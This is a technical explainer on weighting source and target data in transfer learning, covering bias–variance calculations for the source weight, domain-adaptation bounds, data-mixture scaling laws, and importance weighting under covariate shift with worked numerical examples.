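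LightGBM is another model that transferred poorly but was not harmed by pooling. Its AUC fell by 0.079 on average in a hospital system it had not seen, yet adding other systems' records to the local ones barely changed its AUC. One explanation is that decision trees can learn different rules for patients with different characteristics, so source records have little influence where they don't resemble the target's. The antibiotic study fits this explanation. Its boosted-tree models, trained on 7.3 million test results from four hospitals, performed almost identically with and without the hospital's name as an input. Either the hospitals needed similar rules, or the other inputs already gave enough information about the hospital. The study can't show that pooling beat local training, because it tested its Stanford-only and pooled models on different sets of patients.

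Where adding source data helped, a model trained on the source alone usually predicted the target fairly well, as in the Brown corpus tasks. The labels also tended to mean much the same thing in both samples. CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet pictures used the same classes, and Burkhart and colleagues had experts map all three hospital systems' records to common definitions. Gains also tended to be larger when the target sample was too small for the model. None of the studies varies all of these features separately, so these are only tendencies.

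The evidence is clearest for the size of the target sample. Burkhart and colleagues trained local models on increasing numbers of stays and compared them with a model trained only on data from the other two hospital systems. The outside model was generally better when there were very few local stays. The local model became competitive after roughly 3,000 local stays, though the number varied by hospital system and measure.

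## How much total weight should the source receive?

Under naive pooling, the source's total weight u depends only on the sample sizes, not on how closely the source resembles the target. In Daumé's language tasks, choosing u by cross-validation removed the clear losses from pooling. The best u balances the sampling error that source data reduce against the bias they add. Estimating a mean is the simplest problem that shows this balance exactly.

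### Estimating a mean

Suppose a learner wants the mean of some quantity in the target. Every observation has variance 1, there are n = 50 target and m = 1,000 source observations, and the source mean is b = 0.3 above the target mean. The learner's estimate is α times the target average plus u times the source average. Its bias is ub, so its mean squared error is

u²b² + (1 − u)²/n + u²/m.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best source weight:

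u* = (1/n) / (1/n + 1/m + b²) = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001 + 0.09) ≈ 0.18.

| Rule | u | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Best weight | 0.18 | 0.0029 | 0.0135 | 0.0164 |
| Half the weight on each sample | 0.5 | 0.0225 | 0.0053 | 0.0278 |
| Naive pooling | 0.95 | 0.0816 | 0.0010 | 0.0826 |

Pooling makes the error four times as large as using the target data alone. Giving the 1,000 source observations a total weight of 0.18 instead makes the error 18% smaller than using the target data alone, and each source observation then counts 1/91 as much as a target observation.

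With the best weight, the mean squared error is

1 / (n + 1/(b² + 1/m)),

so the source sample is worth 1/(b² + 1/m) extra target observations, which is about 11 here. An infinite source sample would be worth 1/b², or 11.1. Most of the value comes early. The first 11 source observations are worth 5.5 target observations, and the other 989 together add about the same again. A closer source would help far more than a larger one, since with b = 0.1 the same 1,000 observations would be worth 91.

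The weight doesn't have to be exact. The error is a parabola in u, so every weight between 0 and 2u* (0.36 here) beats using the target alone, and half the best weight gives three quarters of the maximum gain. Guessing too low is safer than guessing too high, because weights above 2u* do worse than the target alone.

The best weight also falls as the target sample grows, to about 0.02 at n = 500. A learner who kept u at 0.18 would do worse than with the target alone once n passed about 110, because the squared bias u²b² doesn't shrink as n grows. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves a similar result for linear regression. If synthetic data remain a fixed share of the training set, adding more real and synthetic data generally can't reduce the excess risk below a fixed positive level.

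### When the bias is unknown

The formula for u* contains b, which the learner doesn't know. The difference between the two sample averages estimates b, but its standard error here is √(1/50 + 1/1,000) = 0.145, about half of b. The estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0 to 0.6, which would give weights from 0.95 down to 0.05.

This gets easier when the learner is estimating many means at once. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, connect the problem to Stein's paradox. For three or more means, pulling the sample averages towards an arbitrary point by a suitable amount lowers the expected total squared error, and the data themselves can supply the amount. Here the arbitrary point is the source average. For k means, one standard rule is

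u = (k − 2) / (n × squared distance between the two vectors of averages).

With 100 means, each shifted by 0.3, the squared distance is about 11.1 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so this rule typically gives a weight between 0.16 and 0.19.

With a well-chosen weight, even an unrelated source helps a little on average, though the gain can be tiny. At b = 3, an infinite source sample helps only as much as adding a ninth of a target observation per mean. The guarantee covers only the total error, so some individual estimates may get worse.

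### A bound for classifiers

Most classifiers have no exact error formula like this one, so Ben-David and colleagues derive a weight from an upper bound. Let ĥ be the classifier in H that minimises αR̂_T + uR̂_S, and let h_T be the one with the lowest target risk. Write N = n + m and β = n/N. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(ĥ) ≤ R_T(h_T) + 4 √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) √((2d log(2(N + 1)) + 2 log(8/δ))/N) + 2(1 − α)A.

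The first term on the right is the lowest target risk that any classifier in H achieves, and the other two bound how far ĥ's target risk can exceed it.

The middle term accounts for sampling error. Its last square root is the usual complexity term for N examples and a class of VC dimension d. The square root before it, which equals √(N/n_eff), is the factor by which uneven weights increase the middle term. With n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, this factor is 1 for naive pooling and 3.3 for training on the target alone.

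The last term, 2(1 − α)A, bounds the error added by using the source. Here A is the estimated divergence between the source and target inputs, plus an allowance for error in that estimate, plus the joint error λ. The factor of 2 arises because the proof switches between target risk and mixture risk twice. It replaces the target risk of ĥ with its mixture risk, compares ĥ with h_T on the mixture, and then replaces the mixture risk of h_T with its target risk. Each replacement adds at most (1 − α)A to the bound.

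To find the best α, Ben-David and colleagues drop the first term, the logarithms and most of the constants. Up to a factor of 2, this leaves

g(α) = √d √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) + (1 − α)A.

The minimum is easier to find after writing α = β + x, where x measures the departure from naive pooling. The sum under the root becomes 1/N + x²N/(nm). Setting the derivative to zero and solving for x then gives

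α* = (n/N) (1 + m/√(Nd/A² − nm)) if n < d/A², and α* = 1 otherwise.

In a text-classification example with d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, d/A² is about 3,130. With 1,000 target and 10,000 source examples, the formula gives the target a weight of α* ≈ 0.27, about three times its weight under pooling.

| Rule | α | Sampling part of g | Divergence part of g | g(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1 | 1.27 | 0 | 1.27 |
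| Source only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Naive pooling | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 1.03 |
| Minimum of g | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

Once n reaches 3,130, the bound is smallest at α = 1, even with infinite source data. Using any source data would then make the bound worse. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that it would give suboptimal performance, but the calculation doesn't show this.

The mean-estimation problem has no such cut-off, because its error is the squared bias plus the variance. A very small u adds u²b² to the error, which is negligible next to the reduction in variance of about 2u/n. The bound instead adds the bias itself to the square root of the variance. A small u adds uA to the bound and reduces the square-root term by an amount also proportional to u, so either change can be larger, however small u is. The cut-off may therefore come from the form of the bound, and source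 data could still help a real learner beyond it.

The two calculations also give different answers as the amount of source data, m, grows without limit. With n = 50 and b = 0.3, the best source weight u for estimating the mean levels off at 0.18. In the bound, if n is below the cut-off, the best weight on the target labels, α*, goes to 0.

### There is only one threshold

Ben-David and colleagues describe a second threshold. They write that even with few target examples, a source sample can be too small to justify using, and the learner should ignore it until it grows. The earlier version of the work, by Blitzer and colleagues, mentions only the first.

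The second one doesn't follow from the formula. At α = 1, the slope of g is

g′(1) = √(d/n) − A.

If n is below d/A², this slope is positive, so moving a little weight from the target to the source lowers the bound. The number of source examples does not appear in the slope. Some source weight is therefore optimal for every m above zero, and α* approaches 1 smoothly as m shrinks. These are the values for n = 1,000:

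| Source examples m | Source weight at the minimum of g | Source weight under naive pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

For small m, the best source weight is close to (m/n)(1 − √(nA²/d)), which is proportional to m. Ben-David and colleagues illustrate the two thresholds by plotting α* as a shade from white to black. A value of 0.996 would look black in that plot, which may explain the mistake.

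A second threshold could return if the learner had to estimate the divergence from the inputs of the same small source sample. The plot holds A fixed, but A includes the error in estimating the divergence. In this case A would grow as m shrank, and d/A² could fall below n.

The location of the first threshold depends heavily on the constants that the simplification removes. Restoring the theorem's constants and logarithm moves the threshold from 3,130 target examples to more than 300,000. At n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the best α falls from 0.27 to 0.11, which is almost naive pooling. The bound therefore shows which way α should move as n, m and A change, but it doesn't determine its value.

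### The Amazon review experiment

Blitzer and colleagues compared the shape of the simplified bound with real error curves, and the 2010 paper presents the same experiment. They trained linear classifiers to tell positive Amazon reviews (four or five stars) from negative ones (one or two). The target was reviews of apparel, and the sources were reviews of other products. The features were the most frequent single words and word pairs, and training minimised αR̂_T + uR̂_S with the hinge loss.

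In place of A, the researchers trained another linear classifier to tell apparel reviews from source reviews and took one minus its hinge loss. This separation score is 0 if the two kinds of review are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. With d replaced by 1,600, n = 1,000 and m = 2,500, the simplified bound gives these weights:

| Source | Separation from apparel | α at the minimum of the bound |
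|---|---|---|
| Kitchen and housewares | 0.336 | 0.39 |
| Electronics | 0.447 | 0.43 |
| DVDs | 0.715 | 0.53 |
| Books | 0.780 | 0.56 |

Naive pooling would set α to 0.29 for all four sources. Test error was a roughly convex function of α, like the bound, and the α that minimised the bound gave a low test error in every case. Sources that were easier to separate from apparel led to higher error. With DVDs as the source, increasing n from 250 to 2,000 raised the α that minimised the bound from 0.17 to 0.81, and the α with the lowest test error rose as well. At n = 2,500, Blitzer and colleagues saw no reason to use the DVD reviews, however many they added. For the source sizes they tried, the bound gives an α between 0.91 and 0.99, which also puts little weight on the DVD reviews.

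This is decent evidence that the trade-off has the right shape, but the test was not very demanding. The bound's values are far too high to be estimates of error. For the books and DVDs, the separation score alone is well above ½, the error rate of random guessing. Blitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that they could put each curve's minimum anywhere by choosing its complexity constant separately, so they used 1,600 throughout.

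The experiment also leaves out λ. Ben-David and colleagues argue that λ is small for reviews, since one classifier that knows the positive and negative words should work for every product, but checking this would take many target labels. The separation score is a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem requires an upper bound. All the published curves have the same target, so they don't show how well the method would work where source and target reviewers use words differently.

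### The same formula beyond means

Later work has recovered the mean-estimation formula in more general models. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Optimization of Source Weights and Transfer Quantities in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, study models that the learner fits by maximum likelihood. They replace b² with

t = (θ_S − θ_T)ᵀ J (θ_S − θ_T)/p,

where θ_S and θ_T are the true parameters in the source and target, p is the number of parameters and J is the target's Fisher information matrix. The best weight for each source example, relative to a target example, is 1/(1 + tm). For a single mean with t = 0.09 and m = 1,000, this is the 1/91 found above.

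Zhang and colleagues conclude that the learner should always use the whole source sample, provided it adjusts the source weight. This is consistent with experiments where extra source data raised target error, because naive pooling increases the total source weight with every added example. Under the formula, extra examples reduce the noise in the source average, and each example receives less weight.

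The analysis assumes large samples and parameters that differ by no more than the order of 1/√n. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate t during training. They begin with the target data alone, calculate the weights from the current parameters, and alternate between training and updating the weights. With several sources and ten labelled target images per class, the method improved on strong baselines by an average of 1.3% on DomainNet and 1.4% on Office-Home, two image datasets that each span several visual styles.

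Chen and Feng derive a similar limit for classification. In their model the inputs fill a ball evenly, and a flat boundary through its centre separates the classes. The source labels carry a signal of strength s in the target's direction and another of strength up to τ, the tilt, at right angles to it. For positive s, the lowest worst-case excess risk that any learner can achieve is of the order of

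1 / (n + s²/(1/m + τ²)).

The tilt has the same role as b. Even infinite source data can't contribute more than s²/τ², because knowing the source distribution exactly still leaves several possible target boundaries. A weighted support vector machine reaches this rate with u/α = ms/(n(1 + mτ²)). For n = 50, m = 1,000, s = 1 and τ = 0.3, that again gives u = 0.18. Clearer source labels justify more weight, so doubling s raises u to 0.31.

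The formula also covers a source generated by the learner's own previous model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) considers repeated rounds of training, each on fresh real data and synthetic data from the last model. With equal amounts of each, the best long-run weight on the real data is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. This exceeds one half because the synthetic data also carry the previous model's error. In mean estimation, the expected square of that error settles at 0.62/n, and substituting this for b² gives a source weight of 1/(1 + 1 + 0.62) = 0.38. The final mean squared error is 0.62/n, compared with 0.67/n for naive pooling and 1/n for the real data alone.

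*Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds that, for some linear models with more parameters than examples, the best mixing weight moves in one direction and then back as the ratio of parameters to examples rises.

### Predicting the weight from separate training runs

A learner can also try several weights and compare them on held-out target data. Jain and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs no training on mixtures. Let E_T(n) be the excess target risk after training on n target examples alone, and E_S(m) the excess target risk after training on m source examples alone. Their scaling law predicts that the weighted learner's excess target risk will be about

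u²E_S(∞) + [u²(E_S(m) − E_S(∞))^(1/γ) + α²E_T(n)^(1/γ)]^γ,

where γ describes how quickly error falls with more target data, as in E_T(n) ∝ n^(−γ). For the mean, γ = 1, E_S(∞) = b² and E_T(n) = 1/n, so the law reduces to the exact formula.

Suppose target-only training has an excess risk of 0.10, source-only training has an excess risk of 0.12 that would level off at 0.08 with more source data, and γ = ½. The law then predicts that excess risk is lowest, at 0.074, with a source weight of about 0.49, even though source-only training currently does worse than target-only training.

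Jain and colleagues tested the law by training on mixtures with many different weights and averaging ten runs for each. One test used IMDB film reviews as the target and reviews from Rotten Tomatoes or Goodreads as the source. Another predicted cancer progression from gene activity, with 3,580 women as the target and 3,640 men as the source. A third used two image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, that share no images or classes. The law matched the error curves well for most combinations of n and m. In the film-review experiment with Rotten Tomatoes as the source, training with a good weight beat using either sample alone, while the error from naive pooling could rise as the source grew.

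The source also helped in a simulated regression whose source coefficients were at right angles to the target's. Jain and colleagues explain this as regularisation, since the source pulls the coefficients away from values that fit noise in the target sample. The law is an approximation that assumes error falls at the same rate with source and target data, and that unlimited target data would bring the excess risk to zero. It deviates from the exact calculation available for the simulated regression.

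### Choosing a weight when target data repeat

*Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) applies a similar idea to large models trained on many kinds of text and images. It fits a formula to small training runs with different mixtures, typically with models below 1 billion parameters, and uses the formula to predict the best mixture for models of around 8 billion.

That formula treats every kind of data as unlimited. If target text is scarce, a higher α means repeating it more often. With n target tokens and B training tokens in total, each target token appears r = αB/n times. For example, if a 10-billion-token run draws a tenth of its tokens from a 50-million-token German dataset, each German token appears 20 times.

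*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied this trade-off in more than 2,000 training runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. The targets included German text, mathematics and scientific papers, and the source was abundant general text. As the target data was repeated more often, target loss first fell and then rose. The best number of repetitions grew with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Earlier work on a single repeated corpus had found that repetition was almost as good as new data only up to about four passes. Fresh source text apparently slows overfitting, a benefit the mean-estimation formula doesn't include.

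The best α depended on the model as well as the data. With 50 million German tokens, the target weight that gave the best number of repetitions was 9.5% for the smallest model but only 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model, which memorised the German text faster.

To predict the best α, Sedova and colleagues fit a law in which each further repetition of the target text adds less than the one before. Fitted to the first half of training, the law explained 95% of the weighted variation in German loss in the second half, and 71% when the target was high-quality web text. It worked less well for choosing α. The best mixture would have reached the same loss with 26% fewer training tokens in the median case, and at least 76% fewer in the worst tenth of cases. A law that counted repeated text as new did much worse, with a median of 88%.

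The errors may arise partly because, at a fixed α, the law's predicted loss always falls with more training, so it can't reproduce the rise that Sedova and colleagues observed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* allows for such a rise by fitting separate curves to the training loss, which falls, and to the gap between training and test loss, which grows. Both curves depend on the target's share of the mixture, so one can use a few pilot runs to predict when further repetition will start to raise the test loss.

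## How does weighting correct covariate shift, and what does it cost?

A single source weight u changes how much the whole source counts, but not its mix of inputs. Under covariate shift, the source's labels are right for the target and only this mix is wrong, with some kinds of input too common and others too rare. A learner can correct the mix with importance weights, which give each source example its own weight.

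### Turning source risk into target risk

Write ℓ_h(x) for the expected loss of h at input x, averaged over the labels that x can have. The target risk is the average of ℓ_h(x) over target inputs. Multiplying and dividing by p_S(x) turns it into an average over source inputs:

R_T(h) = Σ p_T(x) ℓ_h(x) = Σ p_S(x) [p_T(x)/p_S(x)] ℓ_h(x) = E_S[w(x) × loss], with w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x).

Statisticians call this step a change of measure, and it works the same way for continuous inputs, with integrals in place of sums. The average weighted loss on m source examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of target risk for any fixed h, even though no label comes from the target.

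The derivation uses the same ℓ_h(x) for both distributions, so P(y|x) must be the same in both. If it isn't, the weighted average estimates the risk on target inputs labelled according to the source P(y|x). In the toy spam filter under label shift, for example, the estimated risk of "never flag" is 35.6%, but the true risk is 10%.

The derivation also divides by p_S(x), so the source must be able to produce every input the target can. The earlier example of a line fitted to y = x² violates this condition because its source inputs lie between 1 and 2 and its target inputs between 0 and 1, so no weighting of the source can recover the target's best line.

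Both conditions hold in the two-input population, where naive pooling picks "always +" and errs on 70% of target inputs. Input a makes up 30% of the target and 90% of the source, so its weight is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The weight of b is 0.7/0.1 = 7. "Always +" errs only on b, so its weighted source risk is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. "Always −" errs only on a, so its weighted source risk is 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. These equal the target risks. With 900 source examples, a weighted learner would pick "always +" only if the sample contained 40 or fewer b's, which is more than five standard deviations below the expected 90.

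### What the weights cost

The average weight is always 1, so the cost depends on how unequal the weights are. For a large source sample, the effective sample size is about m divided by the second moment of the weights, E_S[w²]. In the two-input population this is

0.9 × (1/3)² + 0.1 × 7² = 5,

so the 900 source examples count as about 180. Most of the loss comes from the 90 or so examples of b, which carry 70% of the total weight.

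The effective sample size can mislead because it assumes that the loss varies equally at all inputs. The classifier "always +", for example, makes all its errors on b, where the weights are largest. The weighted estimate of its risk has a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.046 for a plain average over 100 target examples. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by m lowers the standard deviation to 0.023, because a sample with too many b's then has a larger denominator as well as a larger numerator. Normalising the weights in this way makes the estimate slightly biased. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proves that the normalised and unnormalised estimates are close with high probability if the second moment of the weights is finite and the sample is large.

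The second moment of the weights can grow quickly as the shift increases. For two normal distributions of equal width whose means are δ standard deviations apart, it is e^(δ²), which is 2.7 at δ = 1, 55 at δ = 2 and 8,100 at δ = 3. At δ = 3, 10,000 source examples have an effective sample size of little more than one. Small shifts in many features can also make the second moment large, because second moments multiply across independent features. A shift of half a standard deviation gives 1.28 in one feature, but 148 across twenty features.

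Differences in width matter too. If the bell curves have the same mean, the weights' second moment is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 1/√2 (about 0.71) times the target's. The second moment is 1.6 when the ratio of source to target standard deviation is 0.75, 5.6 at 0.71 and infinite at 0.70. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, the source has a standard deviation of 1 and the target 10. The most extreme of m source inputs then gets a weight that grows almost in proportion to m, so a handful of examples largely determines which classifier the learner picks.

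### Weighting the pooled sample

A learner with some target examples can limit this cost by treating the pooled sample as a single sample from the mixture p_α = αp_T + up_S, with α = n/(n + m), and weighting every example by

w_α(x) = p_T(x)/p_α(x).

The change of measure works as before, with the mixture in place of the source. Since p_α(x) is at least αp_T(x), the mixture covers every target input and no weight exceeds 1/α = (n + m)/n.

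With n = 100 and m = 900, the mixture produces a with probability 0.84 and b with probability 0.16. The weights are 0.3/0.84 = 0.36 for a and 0.7/0.16 = 4.4 for b, well below the cap of 10. Their second moment is 3.17, so the 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 315.

| Data and weights | Weight of a | Weight of b | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only, unweighted | 1 | 1 | 100 |
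| Source only, weighted | 0.33 | 7 | 180 |
| Pooled, weighted by p_T/p_α | 0.36 | 4.4 | 315 |

The last figure is larger than 100 + 180 because the mixture weights also scale down the target's examples of a, an input already plentiful in the source. This leaves more of the total weight to divide equally among the b's from both samples.

The effective sample size of the weighted pooled sample also never falls much below n. The second moment of the weights under the mixture equals the average of w_α over target inputs, which is at most (n + m)/n, and dividing n + m by this bound gives n. If source and target share no inputs, as in the line-fitting example, every source weight is zero and the method reduces to training on the target alone. These guarantees require covariate shift and correct weights.

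### What the second moment does to the guarantee

For one fixed classifier, a loss between 0 and 1, and source weights no larger than M, Cortes and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2M log(1/δ)/(3m) + √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/m).

Here R̂_w(h) is the weighted loss on the source sample and d₂ is the second moment of the weights. The last term depends only on δ and on m/d₂, the effective sample size. The largest weight M appears only in the middle term, which shrinks faster than the last term as m grows. In the two-input population, with M = 7, d₂ = 5, m = 900 and δ = 0.05, the middle term is 0.016 and the last is 0.182.

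Simpler bounds multiply the whole error by M. *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Vogel, Achab and colleagues, 2020) gives such a bound for the excess risk of the weighted learner. M is much larger than √d₂ when large weights are rare. If one source example in 1,000 has a weight of 100 and the rest have equal weights, M is 100 but √d₂ is only 3.3.

Cortes and colleagues extend their bound to a finite class of k classifiers by replacing log(1/δ) with log(k/δ). For unbounded weights with a finite second moment, they prove a guarantee in which the error shrinks like m^(−3/8), up to a logarithm, instead of m^(−1/2). They also prove a lower bound for bounded weights: when m is large enough, some classifier's estimated risk is wrong by at least √((d₂ − 1)/(4m)) with probability at least a fixed positive constant. The proof uses a classifier that errs on every input, so its weighted loss is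 the average of the weights, which varies around 1 from sample to sample. Normalising the weights would remove this error, so the lower bound applies only to unnormalised weights.

A simulation in the same paper shows how much the second moment matters. The target inputs clustered around two points in the plane, the source inputs clustered around one of those points and a third, and the learner knew the exact weights. When the source clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, the weighted learner's error fell fairly quickly as the sample grew. When they were 0.3 times as wide, its error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

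### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, found that full weighting can be unstable. Partial weighting, a compromise, raises each weight to a power q between 0 and 1. Setting q = 0 counts all examples equally, and q = 1 applies the full weights. Partial weighting gives the following expected results for the 900 source examples in the two-input population.

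| Power q | Share of the weight on b | Effective sample size | Classifier picked | Target risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 900 | always + | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 553 | always + | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 52% | 303 | always − | 0.3 |
| 1 | 70% | 180 | always − | 0.3 |

Applying half the correction does not help here, because the learner makes the right choice only when b has more than half the weight. At q = 0.75, the choice is so close that sampling noise reverses it in nearly a quarter of samples, even though the effective sample size is larger than at q = 1. Partial weighting is more useful when the fitted classifier changes gradually with the weights. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) fit a straight line to a curve, using 150 source inputs centred on 1 to predict at target inputs centred on 2. In the sample they plot,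 q = 0.5 works very well, but they note that the best value varies between samples.

Clipping replaces every weight above a cap c with c. For a loss between 0 and 1, this lowers the estimated risk by at most the average weight removed, E_S[max(w − c, 0)]. In the two-input population, any cap above 3 leaves b with more than half the total weight, so the learner still makes the right choice on average. A cap of 4 raises the effective sample size from 180 to about 260.

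The bias from clipping depends on how often large weights occur. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes that very large weights are about as rare as extreme values of a normal variable. For N examples, a cap proportional to √(log N) then removes an average weight of at most N⁻³. With N = 1,000, the cap is at least 9.7, and it is higher if the weights are more spread out. This is a strong assumption, which fails even when the source and target are normal distributions with equal variance and different means. In that case the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed, so the weight has a much heavier tail than the assumption allows.

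When large weights are correct, removing them can discard the most important examples. Cortes and colleagues found that clipping made no difference in their simulation with a width ratio of 0.75 until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which raised the error. They expect clipping to be more useful when large weights result from estimation error. Averaging worked better in the same simulation. They sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups, gave each example its group's average weight and chose the number of groups by cross-validation. The error then fell faster with sample size than with the exact weights.

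### Estimating the weights

In practice the learner has to estimate the weights. This requires only inputs, so the target data can be unlabelled. Feng and Tian show that for a bounded loss, using estimated weights ŵ adds at most a constant times the average error |ŵ − w| to the bound on target risk.

Finding the weights is easy when the shift affects only a few known groups. Vogel and colleagues consider populations made up of strata, such as age groups, whose proportions change while the data within each stratum keep the same distribution. Each example's weight is its stratum's share of the target divided by that stratum's share of the source. If a census gives the target shares, the learner only needs to count the source examples in each stratum. Their guarantee gets worse without limit as a stratum's share of the source approaches zero.

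For general inputs, estimating the two densities and dividing one by the other usually works poorly, because a small error in the denominator can produce a large error in the ratio. It can also mean estimating more than the ratio requires. If only one of twenty independent features has shifted, the ratio depends on that feature alone, but each density depends on all twenty. Even estimating the ratio directly can need a lot of data. Feng and Tian quote an error rate for a method that counts source and target inputs in a small ball around x. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average error with 10,000 inputs from each distribution is of order 0.05 for one feature and 0.66 for twenty.

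A more common method trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. Let s(x) be its estimate of the probability that x came from the source. By Bayes' rule,

w(x) = (m/n) × (1 − s(x))/s(x),

where n is the number of target inputs, labelled or not. In the two-input population, 70 of the 160 expected b's come from the target, so s(b) = 90/160 and the weight is 9 × 70/90 = 7. The estimate is fragile where s(x) is close to zero, since a change from 0.02 to 0.01 doubles the weight. The mixture weights avoid this division. For a pooled sample they are simply

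w_α(x) = ((n + m)/n) × (1 − s(x)),

so small errors in s(x) cause only moderate errors in the weight. Feng and Tian also warn about overfitting, because a classifier that memorises which examples came from the source gives them almost no weight. The learner can fit s on a separate sample to avoid this.

Kernel mean matching computes weights for the source examples without estimating a density or a ratio function. It chooses the weights so that the averages of a set of features are the same in the weighted source as in the target. Matching the average of x alone would not determine the weights, so the method uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that implicitly defines a very large set of features. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, two distributions agree on all these averages only if they are identical. The learner minimises the squared difference between the two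 sets of averages while keeping each weight between 0 and a chosen cap and the average weight close to 1. This is a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Its solution gives weights only at the source inputs in the sample.

KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, fits a weight function that the learner can evaluate anywhere. It writes ŵ(x) as a sum of bumps with non-negative coefficients, often centred on the target inputs. It chooses the coefficients that maximise the average of log ŵ(x) over target inputs, subject to ŵ(x) averaging 1 over source inputs. The constraint makes ŵ(x)p_S(x) approximately a probability density, and the maximisation makes this density as close as possible to p_T(x) in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two inputs, KLIEP maximises 0.3 log ŵ(a) + 0.7 log ŵ(b) subject to 0.9ŵ(a) + 0.1ŵ(b) = 1, which again gives ŵ(a) = 1/3 and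 ŵ(b) = 7. Cross-validation can choose the width of the bumps. Feng and Tian note that the known error bounds for KLIEP are too weak for their argument to give a bound on target risk.

Combining the weights with a preliminary predictor f₀ can also limit the harm from bad weights. The doubly robust method in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) uses f₀ to label the target inputs, then applies a correction based on a weighted average of its errors on the source. If the weights are right, the correction removes the bias in f₀. If f₀ is right, its errors on the source average to zero at every input, so wrong weights introduce no bias.

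### Choosing a model with weighted validation

Cross-validation on source data estimates source risk, so it tends to choose too little weighting. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by w(x). Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out version, which holds out one example at a time, gives an unbiased estimate of the target risk of a model trained on one example fewer. The proof holds for any loss and training method, but assumes the weights are known.

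They used weighted validation to choose the power q in the line-fitting task, over 1,000 simulated datasets. The average test error was 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary validation. The best q in hindsight gave 0.069. The results were less striking for a brain–computer interface, which uses electrical signals from the scalp to infer which movement a person intends. Weighted validation gave a lower error than unweighted training on five of fourteen datasets and a higher one on one. It beat ordinary validation on three and never did worse. Each test set had only 30 to 126 recordings, so some of these differences amount to about one misclassified recording.

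An unbiased risk estimate can still be too low in most samples. Suppose b makes up only 0.1% of the source in the two-input population, so its weight is 700, and the learner validates "always +" on 500 source examples. In 61% of samples there is no b, and the estimated risk is zero. In another 30% there is exactly one, and the estimate is 700/500 = 1.4, which is impossible for an error rate. The estimates average 0.7, the true target risk, but a learner who draws one validation sample will probably estimate that the worse classifier makes no errors.

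In *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, Kouw and Loog (2018) found a milder version of this with bell curves, where the source was 0.75 times as wide as the target. They drew 10,000 validation sets of each size. With two examples per set, about twice as many sets underestimated the risk as overestimated it, and the low estimates led to systematically wrong values of a tuning parameter. With 32 or more examples, the effect almost disappeared. But this is a mild shift in one dimension, where the weights have a second moment of only 1.6, and Kouw and Loog expect higher dimensions to need more data. They also expect the skew to reverse if the source is wider than the target.

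Weighted validation did poorly in a larger comparison. In *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023) trained models with eleven adaptation methods and many settings on seven collections of text, images and sensor data. Four simple ways of combining the models, including majority voting and averaging their confidence, each beat weighted validation on at least five of the seven. The comparison favours these methods in one respect, since a combination can outperform every model in it, while validation can only select one model. Importance weights were still useful for estimating how much each model should contribute to a weighted sum, and that sum beat weighted validation on all seven collections.

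### When the model already contains the right answer

If a learner's model contains the true P(y|x), there may be no bias for weighting to correct. Shimodaira showed that in this well-specified case, ordinary maximum likelihood is the most precise weighted-likelihood method in large samples. The lower bound in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* extends this result to all methods, up to a constant factor.

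A one-parameter regression shows what unnecessary weighting costs. Let y = θx plus noise of constant variance, with x = 1 at input a and x = 2 at input b, and the same proportions as before. Both weighted and unweighted least squares are correct on average. But the variance of the weighted estimate is

E_S[w²x²]/(m(E_T[x²])²) = 19.7/(9.61m) = 2.05/m

times the noise variance, against 1/(mE_S[x²]) = 0.77/m without weights. Weighting makes 900 examples as informative as about 340. The unweighted estimate is better because every observation of x = 1 is also evidence about the line at x = 2.

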